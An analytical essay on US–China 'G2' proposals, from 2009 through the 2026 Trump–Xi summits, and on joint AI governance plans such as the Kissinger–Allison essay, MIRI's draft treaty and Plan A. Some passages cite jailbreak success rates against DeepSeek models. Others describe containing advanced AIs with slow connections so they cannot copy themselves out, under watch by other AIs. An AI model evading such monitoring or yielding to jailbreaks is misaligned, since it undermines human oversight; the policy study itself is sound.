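In his reply, *Two's Company*, Bergsten (2009) protested that critics had turned the "caucus" he proposed into a "dominant condominium". He thought China would see a common allied front as encirclement and the allies would refuse to join one. His defence of his own plan was fair. But in the same letter he said he was delighted that Brzezinski and others wanted to extend the G2 well beyond economics, and Economy and Segal's criticism fits that larger version well.

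China's government settled the argument by rejecting the G2 idea. On 20 May 2009, Premier Wen Jiabao told reporters at a China–EU summit in Prague that the idea of the United States and China managing world affairs was "baseless and wrong". According to China Daily's *Wen rejects allegation of China, US monopolizing world affairs in future* (2009), he said that no two countries or group of big powers could resolve every global issue, and that the trend was towards multipolarity, a world with several centres of power.

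The American government was cautious too. As a presidential candidate, Hillary Clinton had called the relationship with China the most important in the world for the new century, according to *The G-2 Chimera* (2010). In July 2009 President Obama said only that it was "as important as any bilateral relationship in the world". The South China Morning Post later wrote that Obama had endorsed the G2, but the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, observed that he had carefully avoided doing so.

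When Obama visited Beijing in November, Wen repeated the rejection to him. Wen said China was still a developing country with a long way to go and would not align itself with any country or bloc. Xinhua's *Wen: China disagrees to so-called G2* (2009) adds that he thought all nations should decide global issues. But he also said that Chinese–American cooperation could play a "unique role" in building a new political and economic order. The Inter Press Service concluded that Beijing wanted recognition for its economic success but balked at sharing global burdens with Washington.

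The Copenhagen climate summit the next month was the best available test of whether the two could lead together, since they produced more than 40% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. *China Defends Wen Jiabao's Role In Copenhagen Talks* (Hornby, 2009) reported that China insisted on keeping even the Europeans' own firm targets out of the final deal. Wen stayed away from a last round of direct talks between national leaders. Britain's climate minister accused China and its allies of hijacking the negotiations, a charge Wen called baffling. Obama then worked out a weak, non-binding accord with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa. China had negotiated as part of a group of developing countries, as its official doctrine would suggest, and the Europeans had little part in the final bargain.

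Relations then deteriorated over issues largely unrelated to the economic agenda. In early 2010 Obama approved an arms sale to Taiwan and met the Dalai Lama, both of which angered China. In March a North Korean attack sank a South Korean warship, the Cheonan, and in November North Korea shelled a South Korean island. China in effect took North Korea's side. In September a dispute over islands claimed by both China and Japan led Washington to confirm that its defence treaty with Japan covered them. Brookings' *The United States and China* (2011) reports that Chinese commentators commonly saw these events as an American plot to contain their country, and it calls the G2 "more illusion than reality".

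### What stopped it

Wen rejected the G2 seven months before Copenhagen, so China's foreign policy doctrine explains his refusal better than the quarrels of 2010, which had not yet happened. The government had long promised never to seek hegemony, and since Deng Xiaoping's time it had tried to keep a low profile while the country grew stronger. Joint leadership would have broken with both policies, and it might also have made China unpopular. The investor Henry C. K. Liu warned, in a critique quoted in the French commentary *Sauver le monde ou sauver les meubles?* (2009), that China would take on a share of the world's resentment of the United States.

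The doctrine also served China's interests. China could claim lighter obligations in trade and climate negotiations as a developing country, a status it would have found hard to defend as co-leader of the world. *No Rush into Marriage* (Godement, 2009), a survey of the debate among Chinese experts, includes a warning from three scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing, who believed that Washington was holding out the prospect of joint management to extract support for the dollar and concessions on intellectual property and human rights. China had reasons of both principle and self-interest to refuse, so we cannot tell from Wen's words alone which mattered more to him.

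Chinese scholars were nonetheless interested in closer cooperation. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University in Shanghai wanted the two countries to agree on new "rules of the game" for the financial system, climate change and even help for unstable countries, which he thought could be a model for the rest of the world. The two governments also kept up their high-level talks. *Chimerica and Australia*, an Australian analysis from the United States Studies Centre, describes both as wanting to continue their bilateral diplomacy while disguising it with multilateral language, which is fairly close to what Bergsten had recommended.

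Clashing interests limited what such talks could achieve. Both governments said they wanted a stable Korean peninsula, for example, but Washington gave priority to removing North Korea's nuclear weapons and Beijing to keeping the North Korean state alive. The talks achieved more on China's currency. Bergsten told the Senate that China's trade-weighted exchange rate had risen by about 30% since 2005, and that its current-account surplus, broadly what it earned abroad beyond what it spent there, had fallen from over 10% of its economy in 2007 to under 3%. He gave the dialogue part of the credit. He was judging his own idea, and the slump in Western demand for Chinese goods must have reduced the surplus too. The talks probably helped because China saw a stronger currency as in its own interest, which Bergsten conceded was necessary.

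The two countries later had a clearer success on climate, without having to call their cooperation a G2. In November 2014 Obama and President Xi Jinping jointly announced their national targets, which helped prepare the way for the Paris Agreement of 2015. Each government chose its own target, and other countries remained free to choose theirs.

Other countries' alarm probably did less to stop the G2 than China's doctrine or the clash of interests. According to Brookings, the proposal "sank like a stone in Washington" and caused far more excitement abroad, especially in countries that stood to lose from it. Godement found that Europeans feared being sidelined. These fears did influence American language. At a U.S. congressional hearing in September 2009, John Podesta, President Clinton's former chief of staff, advised against signalling to America's partners that the two countries would dominate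 the world's institutions. The Obama administration preferred what Brookings called a "G-Several", in which different groups of major powers dealt with different problems. But China had already declined the G2, so the allies never had to block an agreement that both powers wanted.

### Trump revives the name

The International Monetary Fund's *Leading the Way* (2022) outlines Bergsten's later version of the idea, in which China might have more influence over development finance and the United States over monetary affairs, with the two eventually holding roughly equal votes at the IMF. He now wanted to separate economic leadership from national security and disputes about values. This was a sensible response to what had happened in 2010, but the separation would be very hard to make with AI because its civilian and military uses overlap.

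On 30 October 2025, shortly before meeting Xi in Busan, South Korea, Trump announced on social media that "the G2" would soon convene. According to the encyclopedia article *Group of Two*, he afterwards predicted that the meeting would lead to "everlasting peace and success", and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, repeated the phrase "G2 meeting". The meeting's main result was a truce in the two countries' trade war. Unlike Bergsten, who had wanted extensive cooperation without a public name, Trump used the name publicly but offered no programme of joint leadership.

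The Chinese Foreign Ministry did not adopt the term "G2". It repeated Xi's statement in Busan that the two countries could jointly shoulder their responsibility as major powers, and it restated China's commitment to multilateralism and a multipolar world. This answer was milder than Wen's and left out his claim that China was too poor and too far behind to take such a role.

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the two governments adopted a Chinese-style formula, a "constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that both leaders called the relationship the most important in the world, which Obama had avoided doing in 2009. It also argues that Washington had publicly acknowledged China as a peer in AI for the first time. This is a generous reading, since the US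 treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of "two AI superpowers" but also said that the Chinese were substantially behind. He claimed that the two countries could discuss AI only because the United States was ahead.

The Foreign Ministry's language on AI has changed more clearly. On 19 May it said that China and the United States, as two major AI powers, needed to work together on the technology's development and governance for the benefit of humanity. In 2009 Wen had answered a similar invitation by pointing to China's poverty. China now claims to be a leading power in AI and accepts that this brings some responsibility.

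China's formula of "strategic stability" concerns how the two countries treat each other, and China has not accepted joint rule over others. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where it means that neither side has reason to strike first. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed to draw up an action plan for strategic stability, but the Chinese ministry published no details or timetable. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official, expected the following summit to bring mostly stability as well, and told Reuters "that's enough" (AsiaOne, *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*, 2026).

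In Shenzhen, Xi also hosted the first summit of China, the United States and Russia. Trump had pushed for it, but it suited Beijing because a summit of three powers looks more like a multipolar world than a summit of two.

### Which obstacles remain

China's doctrine is still an obstacle to anything resembling joint rule of the world by two powers, and Beijing is promoting its own new international organisation for AI. China also remains reluctant to take on burdens, though for a different reason. Shen says that China has learned to fulfil its promises step by step, and AsiaOne explains that holding back gives it leverage if Washington becomes tougher. China is on course to buy the soybeans it promised for 2026, but it has made only a fraction of the other promised farm purchases, and its rare-earth exports remain far below their earlier level. China would use the same tactic in a deal on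 AI, where delay would do more damage than it does with soybeans.

The clash of interests is more serious for AI than it was for the original G2. In 2009 the two governments could argue about Taiwan and Tibet and still discuss exchange rates. On the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, a new American rule took effect that further restricts China's access to advanced AI chips. Chips are central to most plans for governing AI, so the two countries would have to negotiate about the same technology they are fighting over. Xi also warned at the meeting that American conduct on Taiwan could set back the whole relationship.

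Talk of a G2 still alarms US allies, but they have less influence over how Washington uses the term than they did when Obama chose his words to reassure them. Trump uses the name himself. China's refusal to share formal leadership may now protect third countries more than American caution does. But it would not protect them from the kind of informal understanding Bergsten recommended, which the two governments would not need to announce.

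## What did Kissinger and Allison propose, and who has taken it up?

The best-known proposal for AI also begins with an informal understanding between the two governments. In October 2023, Henry Kissinger and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison urged the American and Chinese presidents to discuss the dangers of AI in private, as a first step towards a worldwide system of control, which they called AI arms control. Most later advocates propose only the talks, but a few go further and want the two countries to set terms for everyone else.

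### The argument of the essay

Kissinger and Allison discussed AI with technology leaders for two years before writing *The Path to AI Arms Control*. They conceded that nobody could say how dangerous the technology would become. But they thought a catastrophe was plausible enough that governments should act immediately and revise their measures as they learned more.

Their main evidence is that the United States and the Soviet Union found shared interests while each was trying to defeat the other. Both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Each also worried that terrorists might seize the other's weapons, so they told each other how they guarded their own. In *The National Insecurity of AI*, Allison (2024) later ranked what each superpower would have preferred: being the only nuclear power, then one of two, then one of a few. This ranking is the best reason in either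 text for a condominium, because it shows why two enemies would share an interest in keeping everyone else out.

Kissinger and Allison then dismiss several remedies that were popular in 2023. Elon Musk wanted a six-month pause in AI development, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to abolish the technology, and the researcher Gary Marcus wanted a global body to control it. Kissinger and Allison compare these ideas to the failed early plans to control nuclear weapons, which would also have required the leading states to give up some of their sovereignty. They think a workable plan has to leave the great powers in charge of their own AI programmes.

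The remaining premises were that only the United States and China had the talent, research institutes and computing capacity to train the most advanced models, and that they had a narrow window to agree on restraints before countries built AI into their security systems. The first still largely holds, but the window has partly closed. According to figures Ferguson cites, the Pentagon's Maven system, which uses AI to help find and hit targets, had more than 20,000 users by May 2025. Strong open-weight Chinese models are also in circulation.

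### What the essay asks for

Kissinger and Allison wanted each country to act domestically first. In the United States, the president and Congress would appoint a commission of former leaders from business, politics, the military and intelligence. It would propose mandatory safeguards, including stress tests for extreme risks before a company released a model and continuous assessment of the computing capacity that advanced models need.

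Meanwhile, Presidents Biden and Xi would meet, perhaps at the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco that November. Each would explain how he judged the risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses of AI, and how it stopped its companies from exporting dangers. A joint advisory group of scientists and other experts would prepare the next round of talks. As in existing Track 2 dialogues, its members would not formally represent their governments. Later, countries with advanced AI programmes would negotiate an international framework and an agency comparable to the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate.

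In its early stages, the plan binds only American and Chinese companies. Each government enforces its own national laws, and no other country needs to agree. More countries join the negotiations in the last stage, but the essay does not settle whether states without advanced AI programmes would have a say or who would punish violations. The plan is a condominium only in a weak sense, because the two powers start the work and a larger group is supposed to finish it.

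Kissinger and Allison reject a global body for AI because great powers will not subordinate themselves to one, yet they propose an agency like the IAEA. The two positions are consistent if the agency would exempt the great powers' own AI systems, as the IAEA exempts their nuclear weapons. But it would then inspect every country except the two with the most dangerous systems, which would be much closer to joint rule than anything the essay spells out. If it also inspected American and Chinese laboratories, it would require the sacrifice that Kissinger and Allison say no great power has ever made.

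Allison became more doubtful within a year. In 2023 he and Kissinger had called the differences between AI and nuclear weapons at least as significant as the similarities, and in 2024 Allison called the differences more significant. He still favoured talks with China, but he reported that almost all American security experts agreed the United States must stay ahead. He also predicted that, without a major catastrophe, Washington would be no more successful at limiting AI than it had been at limiting social media companies. If he is right, the plan fails at its first step, which requires the government to impose mandatory safeguards.

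Allison's more recent interviews are about the wider U.S.-China relationship. In Mecklin (2025), *Harvard's Graham Allison on the second Trump administration*, he imagines Trump and Xi agreeing on a "partnership for peace". In Xu (2026), *Graham Allison Sees 'Mutual Deterrence' Stabilizing China-U.S. Relations*, he argues that each country can now badly hurt the other economically, China through rare earths, and that this has steadied both. He was not talking about AI, but the point could help his earlier case, since trade already makes the two countries vulnerable to each other in a way that AI does not.

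### Talks without limits

The idea of acting before the technology matures predates the essay. From October 2019 to October 2020, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general who then headed the Brookings Institution, helped lead three unofficial dialogues on military AI. In Fu and Allen (2020), *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, Allen notes that serious debate about cybersecurity started only after people had built and exploited the networks, and he hoped to do better with AI weapons. The participants discussed which targets and which data should be off limits. The Chinese side suggested grading weapons on five levels of autonomy to make it clearer where humans had to stay involved.

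Fu and Allen wanted norms for weapons under existing international law, whereas Kissinger and Allison worried about general-purpose models. Fu also wrote that one or two countries could not solve the problem alone, and presented Chinese–American talks as a contribution to wider cooperation. Her centre at Tsinghua University, CISS, has since criticised Beijing as well as Washington. According to a commentary it published on the renewed official dialogue, China has not publicly set out a clear agenda and has let the United States shape many of the proposed topics.

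Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, took part in the first official attempts. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) thinks that Track 2 talks are useful but no substitute for direct meetings between senior officials. He still cites nuclear diplomacy as proof that rivals can manage a dangerous technology, but wants "more innovative approaches than arms control". He asks for sustained talks but proposes no joint limits.

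Knight and Singer (2026) offer a more detailed plan in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*. They argue that the United States has a selfish interest in safer Chinese models. American government research found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. Common techniques for getting round a model's safety controls drew harmful answers from DeepSeek's models 94% of the time, compared with 8% for similar American models.

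Knight and Singer propose that the two countries share methods for finding dangers but keep the findings secret. For example, the countries could discuss how to run a laboratory study in which people with different levels of skill try to make a harmless stand-in for a dangerous substance, some with a model's help and some with published literature alone. They would not reveal which prompts produced useful help. They could also compare safeguards outside a model, such as content filters, but not those that require access to its inner workings.

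This is the easiest of the plans to start, since neither side has to slow down or trust the other very far. But anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can leave out the external filters, which are the safeguards the two governments could most safely discuss. Those safeguards would therefore be least effective for many of China's leading models, which are open-weight.

Knight and Singer also favour bringing in experts who are close to government but outside it, because at official talks in Geneva in 2024 the Americans sent technical specialists and the Chinese sent mostly diplomats. Their proposal is close to the advisory group that Kissinger and Allison wanted. Writing separately for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer (2026) adds that some protections, such as better security at biological laboratories, must be worldwide, and that the two powers should build the foundation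 for everyone else. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, his Carnegie colleague Matt Sheehan (2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", which he calls modest but vital.

### Rules for other countries

The columnist Thomas Friedman and Craig Mundie, a former head of research at Microsoft, took the opposite approach in 2025. In *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, Friedman predicts that AI will be in almost every product, from cars to artificial hips, and that the two countries will stop buying each other's goods unless they can trust the AI inside. Mundie proposes a "trust adjudicator", a layer of software in every AI system that checks each action before the system carries it out. It would apply each country's laws first and, where no law applied, widely shared moral ideas. Mundie and some colleagues had tried training a model on 200 fables from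 two countries, a small experiment that he found promising.

This proposal is the clearest case of joint rule among those that followed the essay. Three working groups would develop the technology, the law and the diplomacy. Washington and Beijing would then require other countries to meet the same principles if they wanted to trade or connect with the two powers' AI systems. Other countries could help build the system, but those that refused would be excluded from the two largest AI markets.

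Engineers are also far from knowing how to build the adjudicator, and Friedman admits that the project may be impossible. Applying local law avoids an argument about values, but it would make an American company's product enforce Chinese censorship in China. People who download an open-weight model could also try to remove the adjudicator.

By May 2026, when new American models had proved able to find and exploit serious software flaws, the pair were asking for less. In *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe*, published in The New York Times, Mundie wants the two countries to control the distribution of such models and build defences against them, "if only on this narrow issue".

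Ferguson also wants the two countries to use their "duopoly" to stop the spread of models as capable as Mythos, the Anthropic model that prompted much of this concern. He would have the companies agree to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. His plan is closer to the Non-Proliferation Treaty than the 2023 essay's proposal was. There is little time to carry it out, because Anthropic estimated in the spring of 2026 that others would match Mythos within six to 18 months, and the six-month mark has already passed.

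Hours before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company would support a global AI governance body led by the United States with China as a member, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). In July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a US-led forum that would set standards and make AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that he also opposed letting any single country dominate the technology.

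Access to American AI might attract countries without strong models, and OpenAI would gain customers among them. It gives China little reason to join, since China has its own models and has objected for years to American leadership of international institutions. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane makes the invitation harder for China to accept by presenting the same effort as part of a "democratic vision for AI".

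Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, would include all countries from the start. In *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, Greminger (2026) supports the Strategic Foresight Group's idea for a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk. Its members would agree on definitions of extreme risk, minimum safeguards and ways of responding together. He points out that even in the past two years states have agreed on a UN cybercrime convention and an ocean treaty. A light compact is easier to sign because it requires little of its members, but it might change little for the same reason. Neither of his examples required a great power to hold back a technology it thought its security depended on.

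| Proposal | Whom would it bind? | Who else would have a vote? | Who would enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan | The two governments, and only to talk | Nobody | Nobody |
| Knight and Singer | Nobody, since the exchange is voluntary | Nobody, though Britain could mediate | Each side, by ending the exchange |
| Fu and Allen | Armed forces of states that accept the norms | States that help to write the norms | Each state, under international law |
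| Greminger | States that join the compact | All members | Not settled |
| OpenAI's forum | Countries and companies that want the technology | Members, under American leadership | Probably the United States, by withholding technology |
| Ferguson | American and Chinese companies, then third states | Not settled | The two powers |
| Friedman | Anyone who trades or connects with the two | Those who join in building the system | The two powers, by refusing trade and access |

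### Testing the nuclear analogy

Kissinger and Allison name three differences between AI and nuclear weapons: AI is privately owned, digital products are hard to count, and AI advances too fast for long negotiations. Critics have pressed all three points and added others.

Kissinger and Allison feared that competing AI companies would give too little weight to national interests. One response is to include the companies in the agreement, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggest in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so closely mixed that inspectors would have to see a country's economic and military secrets.

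Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisably different from commercial AI, for instance through watermarks or separate hardware. Companies would join to win government business and avoid losing markets. The cartel would help governments tell weapons from commercial products. It would do much less about criminals misusing commercial AI or commercial AI escaping human control, which are the dangers most of the other proposals address.

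Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, think the analogy with nuclear arms control is a category error. The same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email with no change that an inspector could see. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the section containing this argument. They expect China to sign a treaty and cheat while American courts hold American companies to it, and they cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms control. They want the United States to deny its rivals chips, software, cloud access and talent instead.

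They are right that nobody can count the uses of a model. But they say inspections and ceilings cannot work for computing power, while their own policy depends on keeping track of chips. They describe how poorly this tracking works now, citing three men in Singapore who allegedly obtained servers with restricted chips by lying about where they were going. If the United States could police chips well enough to keep them from China, it could probably count them well enough to support a limited agreement. Cheating is also less of a worry in an exchange of testing methods, because there is little to cheat on.

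Another objection is that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up, so China will not either. Ferguson answers that China needs limits now because it is behind and has reason to fear an American cyberattack. He thinks the United States would benefit too, since a frightened China might try to take control of Taiwan and its chip factories. Dodge and Hochberg agree that China is behind and would gain from limits, but they see this as a reason for the United States to refuse. Ferguson's comparison with the late 1940s works against his argument, because the Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable then, and it rejected the American plan and built a bomb.

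The problem of speed has become clearer since 2023. According to Sullivan, negotiating a simple joint statement in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons took more than a year. Chinese models trail American ones by less time than that. Sullivan also notes that nuclear negotiators basically knew what their weapons could do, whereas experts disagree about whether AI will change the world in a few years or over decades. This uncertainty is one reason to start with testing methods, which can be updated as the models change.

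Part of the nuclear comparison holds despite these objections. In Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to let one nuclear power disarm another in a surprise attack, because the attacker could not rehearse it realistically and the defender could use decoys and change its routines. He worries more that individuals and small groups will acquire weapons of mass destruction. If he is right, the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better precedent for AI than the treaties that limited the superpowers' own missiles. That supports Kissinger and Allison's view that the United States and China have a shared interest, but it also favours agreements that put the heaviest duties on other countries.

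The nuclear arms control system is in worse condition than when Kissinger and Allison praised it. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement. The paper argues that a return to the old treaties is unlikely to work because there are now three major nuclear powers instead of two. It describes agreements on the use of AI in nuclear forces as more promising, but that is a much smaller subject than frontier AI.

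The analogy may also appeal less to Beijing than to Washington. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) describes a meeting in Beijing at which an American brought up the nuclear coordination that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," his counterpart replied. This was a single remark by an unnamed person, but China has another reason to dislike the comparison, since Kennedy had hoped to use the test ban to stop China from building a bomb.

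Knight and Singer offer a newer precedent. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an outcry among scientists abroad, China punished him, outlawed unauthorised editing of inheritable genes and set up a national ethics committee. This shows that Beijing will adopt foreign safety standards when it sees a benefit. But it gave up little strategic advantage by doing so, and it would give up more by accepting limits on AI.

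### A coalition without China

An Australian reply appeared a month after the original essay. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* (2023) doubts that Washington could persuade Beijing to help stop the spread of dangerous AI while enforcing chip controls aimed at China. The United States similarly negotiated nuclear treaties with the Soviet Union during the Cold War while keeping a Western embargo on advanced technology. But the Soviets could make their own warheads, whereas the chip controls withhold the main ingredient of AI.

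Instead, the article would begin with the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. The group dates from the Iran–Iraq war, when its founders wanted to keep the ingredients of poison gas off the battlefield. Its members could now extend their controls to AI models that help people build such weapons. They already cooperate and could start without a summit or a settlement with Beijing.

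China does not belong to the group, though, and a model can be downloaded across a border without going through customs, as a chemical must. The coalition could restrain its own companies and agree on common tests, but it could not stop a Chinese company from publishing a model that failed them. The article itself acknowledges that containing AI's dangers worldwide will require China's help.

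## What do the plans for a joint regime over superintelligence contain?

Two groups of AI researchers have published detailed plans for a regime led by Washington and Beijing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, released a draft treaty in November 2025 that would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published "AI 2040: Plan A" in July 2026. "Plan A" would slow AI down and permit superintelligence in about 2040. Both plans start with the two powers and end with rules for every country, which goes well beyond anything Kissinger and Allison spelled out.

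### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They fear that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, and they argue that even a 10% chance of this would justify stopping development. Nobody knows how far developers can safely go, so the treaty would ban steps towards superintelligence as well as superintelligence itself.

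They also argue that the treaty has to cover every country, because they estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that another country would catch up a couple of years into a pause by the two powers alone.

The treaty measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

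| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Owning a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take a week to reach the lower training threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Well-known models already exceed the upper threshold. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the threshold by mid-2025. People could keep using these models but could not improve them much.

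For a training run between the two thresholds, a government must first submit the code, the data and an estimate of the computation. An American and a Chinese inspector must then both approve the run in writing at the site. The developers may use only methods on an approved list. A French university that wanted to train a model on 16 chips for two weeks would need permission from both the United States and China, unless its project had an exemption, such as one for medicine or self-driving cars.

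Each member has 120 days to find its larger chip clusters and bring them into declared facilities. Private owners keep their chips, and big data centres stay where they are. Inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use show what the chips are doing. If the inspectors cannot tell, the operator must switch the chips off. Inspectors also track newly made chips from the factory to the data centre.

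Scher and colleagues would restrict research too, which they admit is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. If that continued for ten years, a training run that now takes 16 H100 chips two years would take the same chips about 18 minutes, and no inspector could keep up. The treaty would restrict work on more efficient training, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips. Each country would punish its own violators, and American and Chinese officials could interview researchers anywhere in the coalition.

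### Who decides under the MIRI draft

An Executive Council runs the coalition. Its only initial members are the United States and China, and it acts only when both agree. The Council appoints the head of a technical body that tracks chips, monitors training and adjusts the limits. Each Council member can veto the body's actions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change a limit immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

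Other members can suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years. The Council can invite some of them to its discussions, but they have no vote. It can also amend the treaty without their consent, so a country that joins accepts in advance any amendments the two powers later agree on. Scher and colleagues say the Council is modeled on the IAEA's governing board, but that board has 35 members and can decide by vote. They leave the final number of Council seats open and expect other strong states to bargain for them.

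In return, members could keep AI chips, run existing models and make new chips under supervision. Countries outside the coalition would receive no AI chips except by special permission. They would need permission to buy any chip made with a 28-nanometre process or a finer one, which includes the processors in modern phones and laptops. They could still rent monitored computing power from members, although Scher and colleagues suggest ending that access if necessary. Taiwan could follow the rules without formally joining, as it already does with nuclear inspections.

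If a country appears to be working towards superintelligence, members would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, any member could take "Protective Actions", the draft's term for measures that include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes. That member would have to publish its reasons, limit the harm to civilians and stop once the threat had gone. It could not annex territory or overthrow the government. The other members agree in advance not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action afterwards.

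Leaving the treaty would be harder than leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country would have to give a year's notice and use that year to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. It could still be a target of Protective Actions. The United States and China seem unlikely to obey this rule, so in practice it would bind only other countries.

The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions once researchers had a several-year record of solving alignment problems (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) and experts agreed that the methods work for superintelligence.

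### Plan A

Plan A is a story set in the near future, with technical supplements. The AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text, explains the plan at length in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the story, the American government makes only good decisions, while every other government pursues its own interests and cheats when it benefits from doing so. The plan therefore tests whether a deal could work if the American government wanted one, but offers little evidence about whether it will want one.

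The deal comes in 2029, when the United States has a clear lead and its government has concluded that it cannot slow its own companies while China keeps racing. China agrees because it also fears losing control and prefers an enforced tie to the defeat it expects. Tom Larsen's colleagues at the project want the change to superintelligence to take a decade or so. "We're currently on track for this really scary status quo," Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026), meaning a transition of about a year.

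Under the plans, the two governments start by taking joint control of chips. The few companies that design or make AI chips are all in the two countries or in places that depend on one of them, so the governments can order those companies to supply only licensed customers. The governments then trace the chips already in use through sales records and power consumption, and Alexander reports that the project expects them to find 98.5%. Those chips go to licensed data centres that the other side may audit. The monitoring equipment does not exist yet and would take one or two years to develop. According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, all countries also stop training new models while they negotiate the permanent rules.

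In the scenario, companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba resume training better models in the early 2030s, under a capability ceiling that the two governments raise together. The companies have to publish their research so that nobody can hide a dangerous discovery. Governments also try to slow the discovery of more efficient methods, and most of the permitted progress comes from adding chips. The reason, according to *Additional research for Plan A*, from the same project, is that a secret AI program can copy a published method but not chips.

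Each country can also destroy the other's AI computers if it is willing to lose its own, because the newest machines are located where the other side can reach them. The scenario calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi describes it as a version of MAIM, an earlier proposal in which rival states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects as a deterrent.

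AI development pauses in 2035 at about the level of the best human experts. Companies keep these systems in guarded data centres with connections too slow for a model to copy itself out, and AIs from other companies and countries watch them for suspicious behaviour. Very large numbers of them then work on alignment. By about 2040 the governments trust the resulting AIs enough to give them control of the most dangerous state powers, including nuclear weapons, while elected and party leaders still make ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards. Alexander says the date mainly suits the story and that the world should wait until 2100 if the AIs advise it.

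### What Plan A offers other countries

Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as basically an arms control deal. This description fits the first stage, when the United States and China mainly restrain each other, but the rules later cover everyone. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the deal would grow to include all states with major AI programmes or a role in the chip supply, and that there would be no single global regulator.

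Alexander more bluntly calls the other countries observers who sort of vote but not really. They would follow the rules and receive data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth that AI creates. He says including them is not strictly necessary, because no other country could do much with AI on its own.

The scenario itself has a vague rule for banning training methods. It would ban whatever a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider unsafe, according to a passage quoted in the critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* The United States and China would have most of the clout, so this differs little from Alexander's description.

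Other countries would still gain more technology than under MIRI's draft treaty, which would not allow a country without a frontier model to build one. Published research would help companies in other countries catch up, and Kokotajlo presents this spread of frontier AI to more companies and countries as one of the plan's main protections against a concentration of power.

| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
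|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stop progress until superintelligence is safe to build | Slow progress, use advanced AI to solve alignment, then build superintelligence |
| Membership | The two powers first, then as many states as possible | The two powers first, then states with AI programmes or chip industries, and eventually all |
| Voting | Council members only, each with a veto | No fixed procedure; influence depends on power |
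| Limits | Caps on training, chip clusters and research | A rising ceiling on capability, with a pause in 2035 |
| Sanctions on outsiders | No AI chips, then economic pressure, then possibly force | Presumably no licensed chips and no share of the benefits |
| Benefits for outsiders who join | Supervised use and production of chips, and use of existing models | Data centres, new models, published research and a share of the wealth |
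| End date | None | About 2040, or later if the AIs advise it |

### A third state builds a secret data centre

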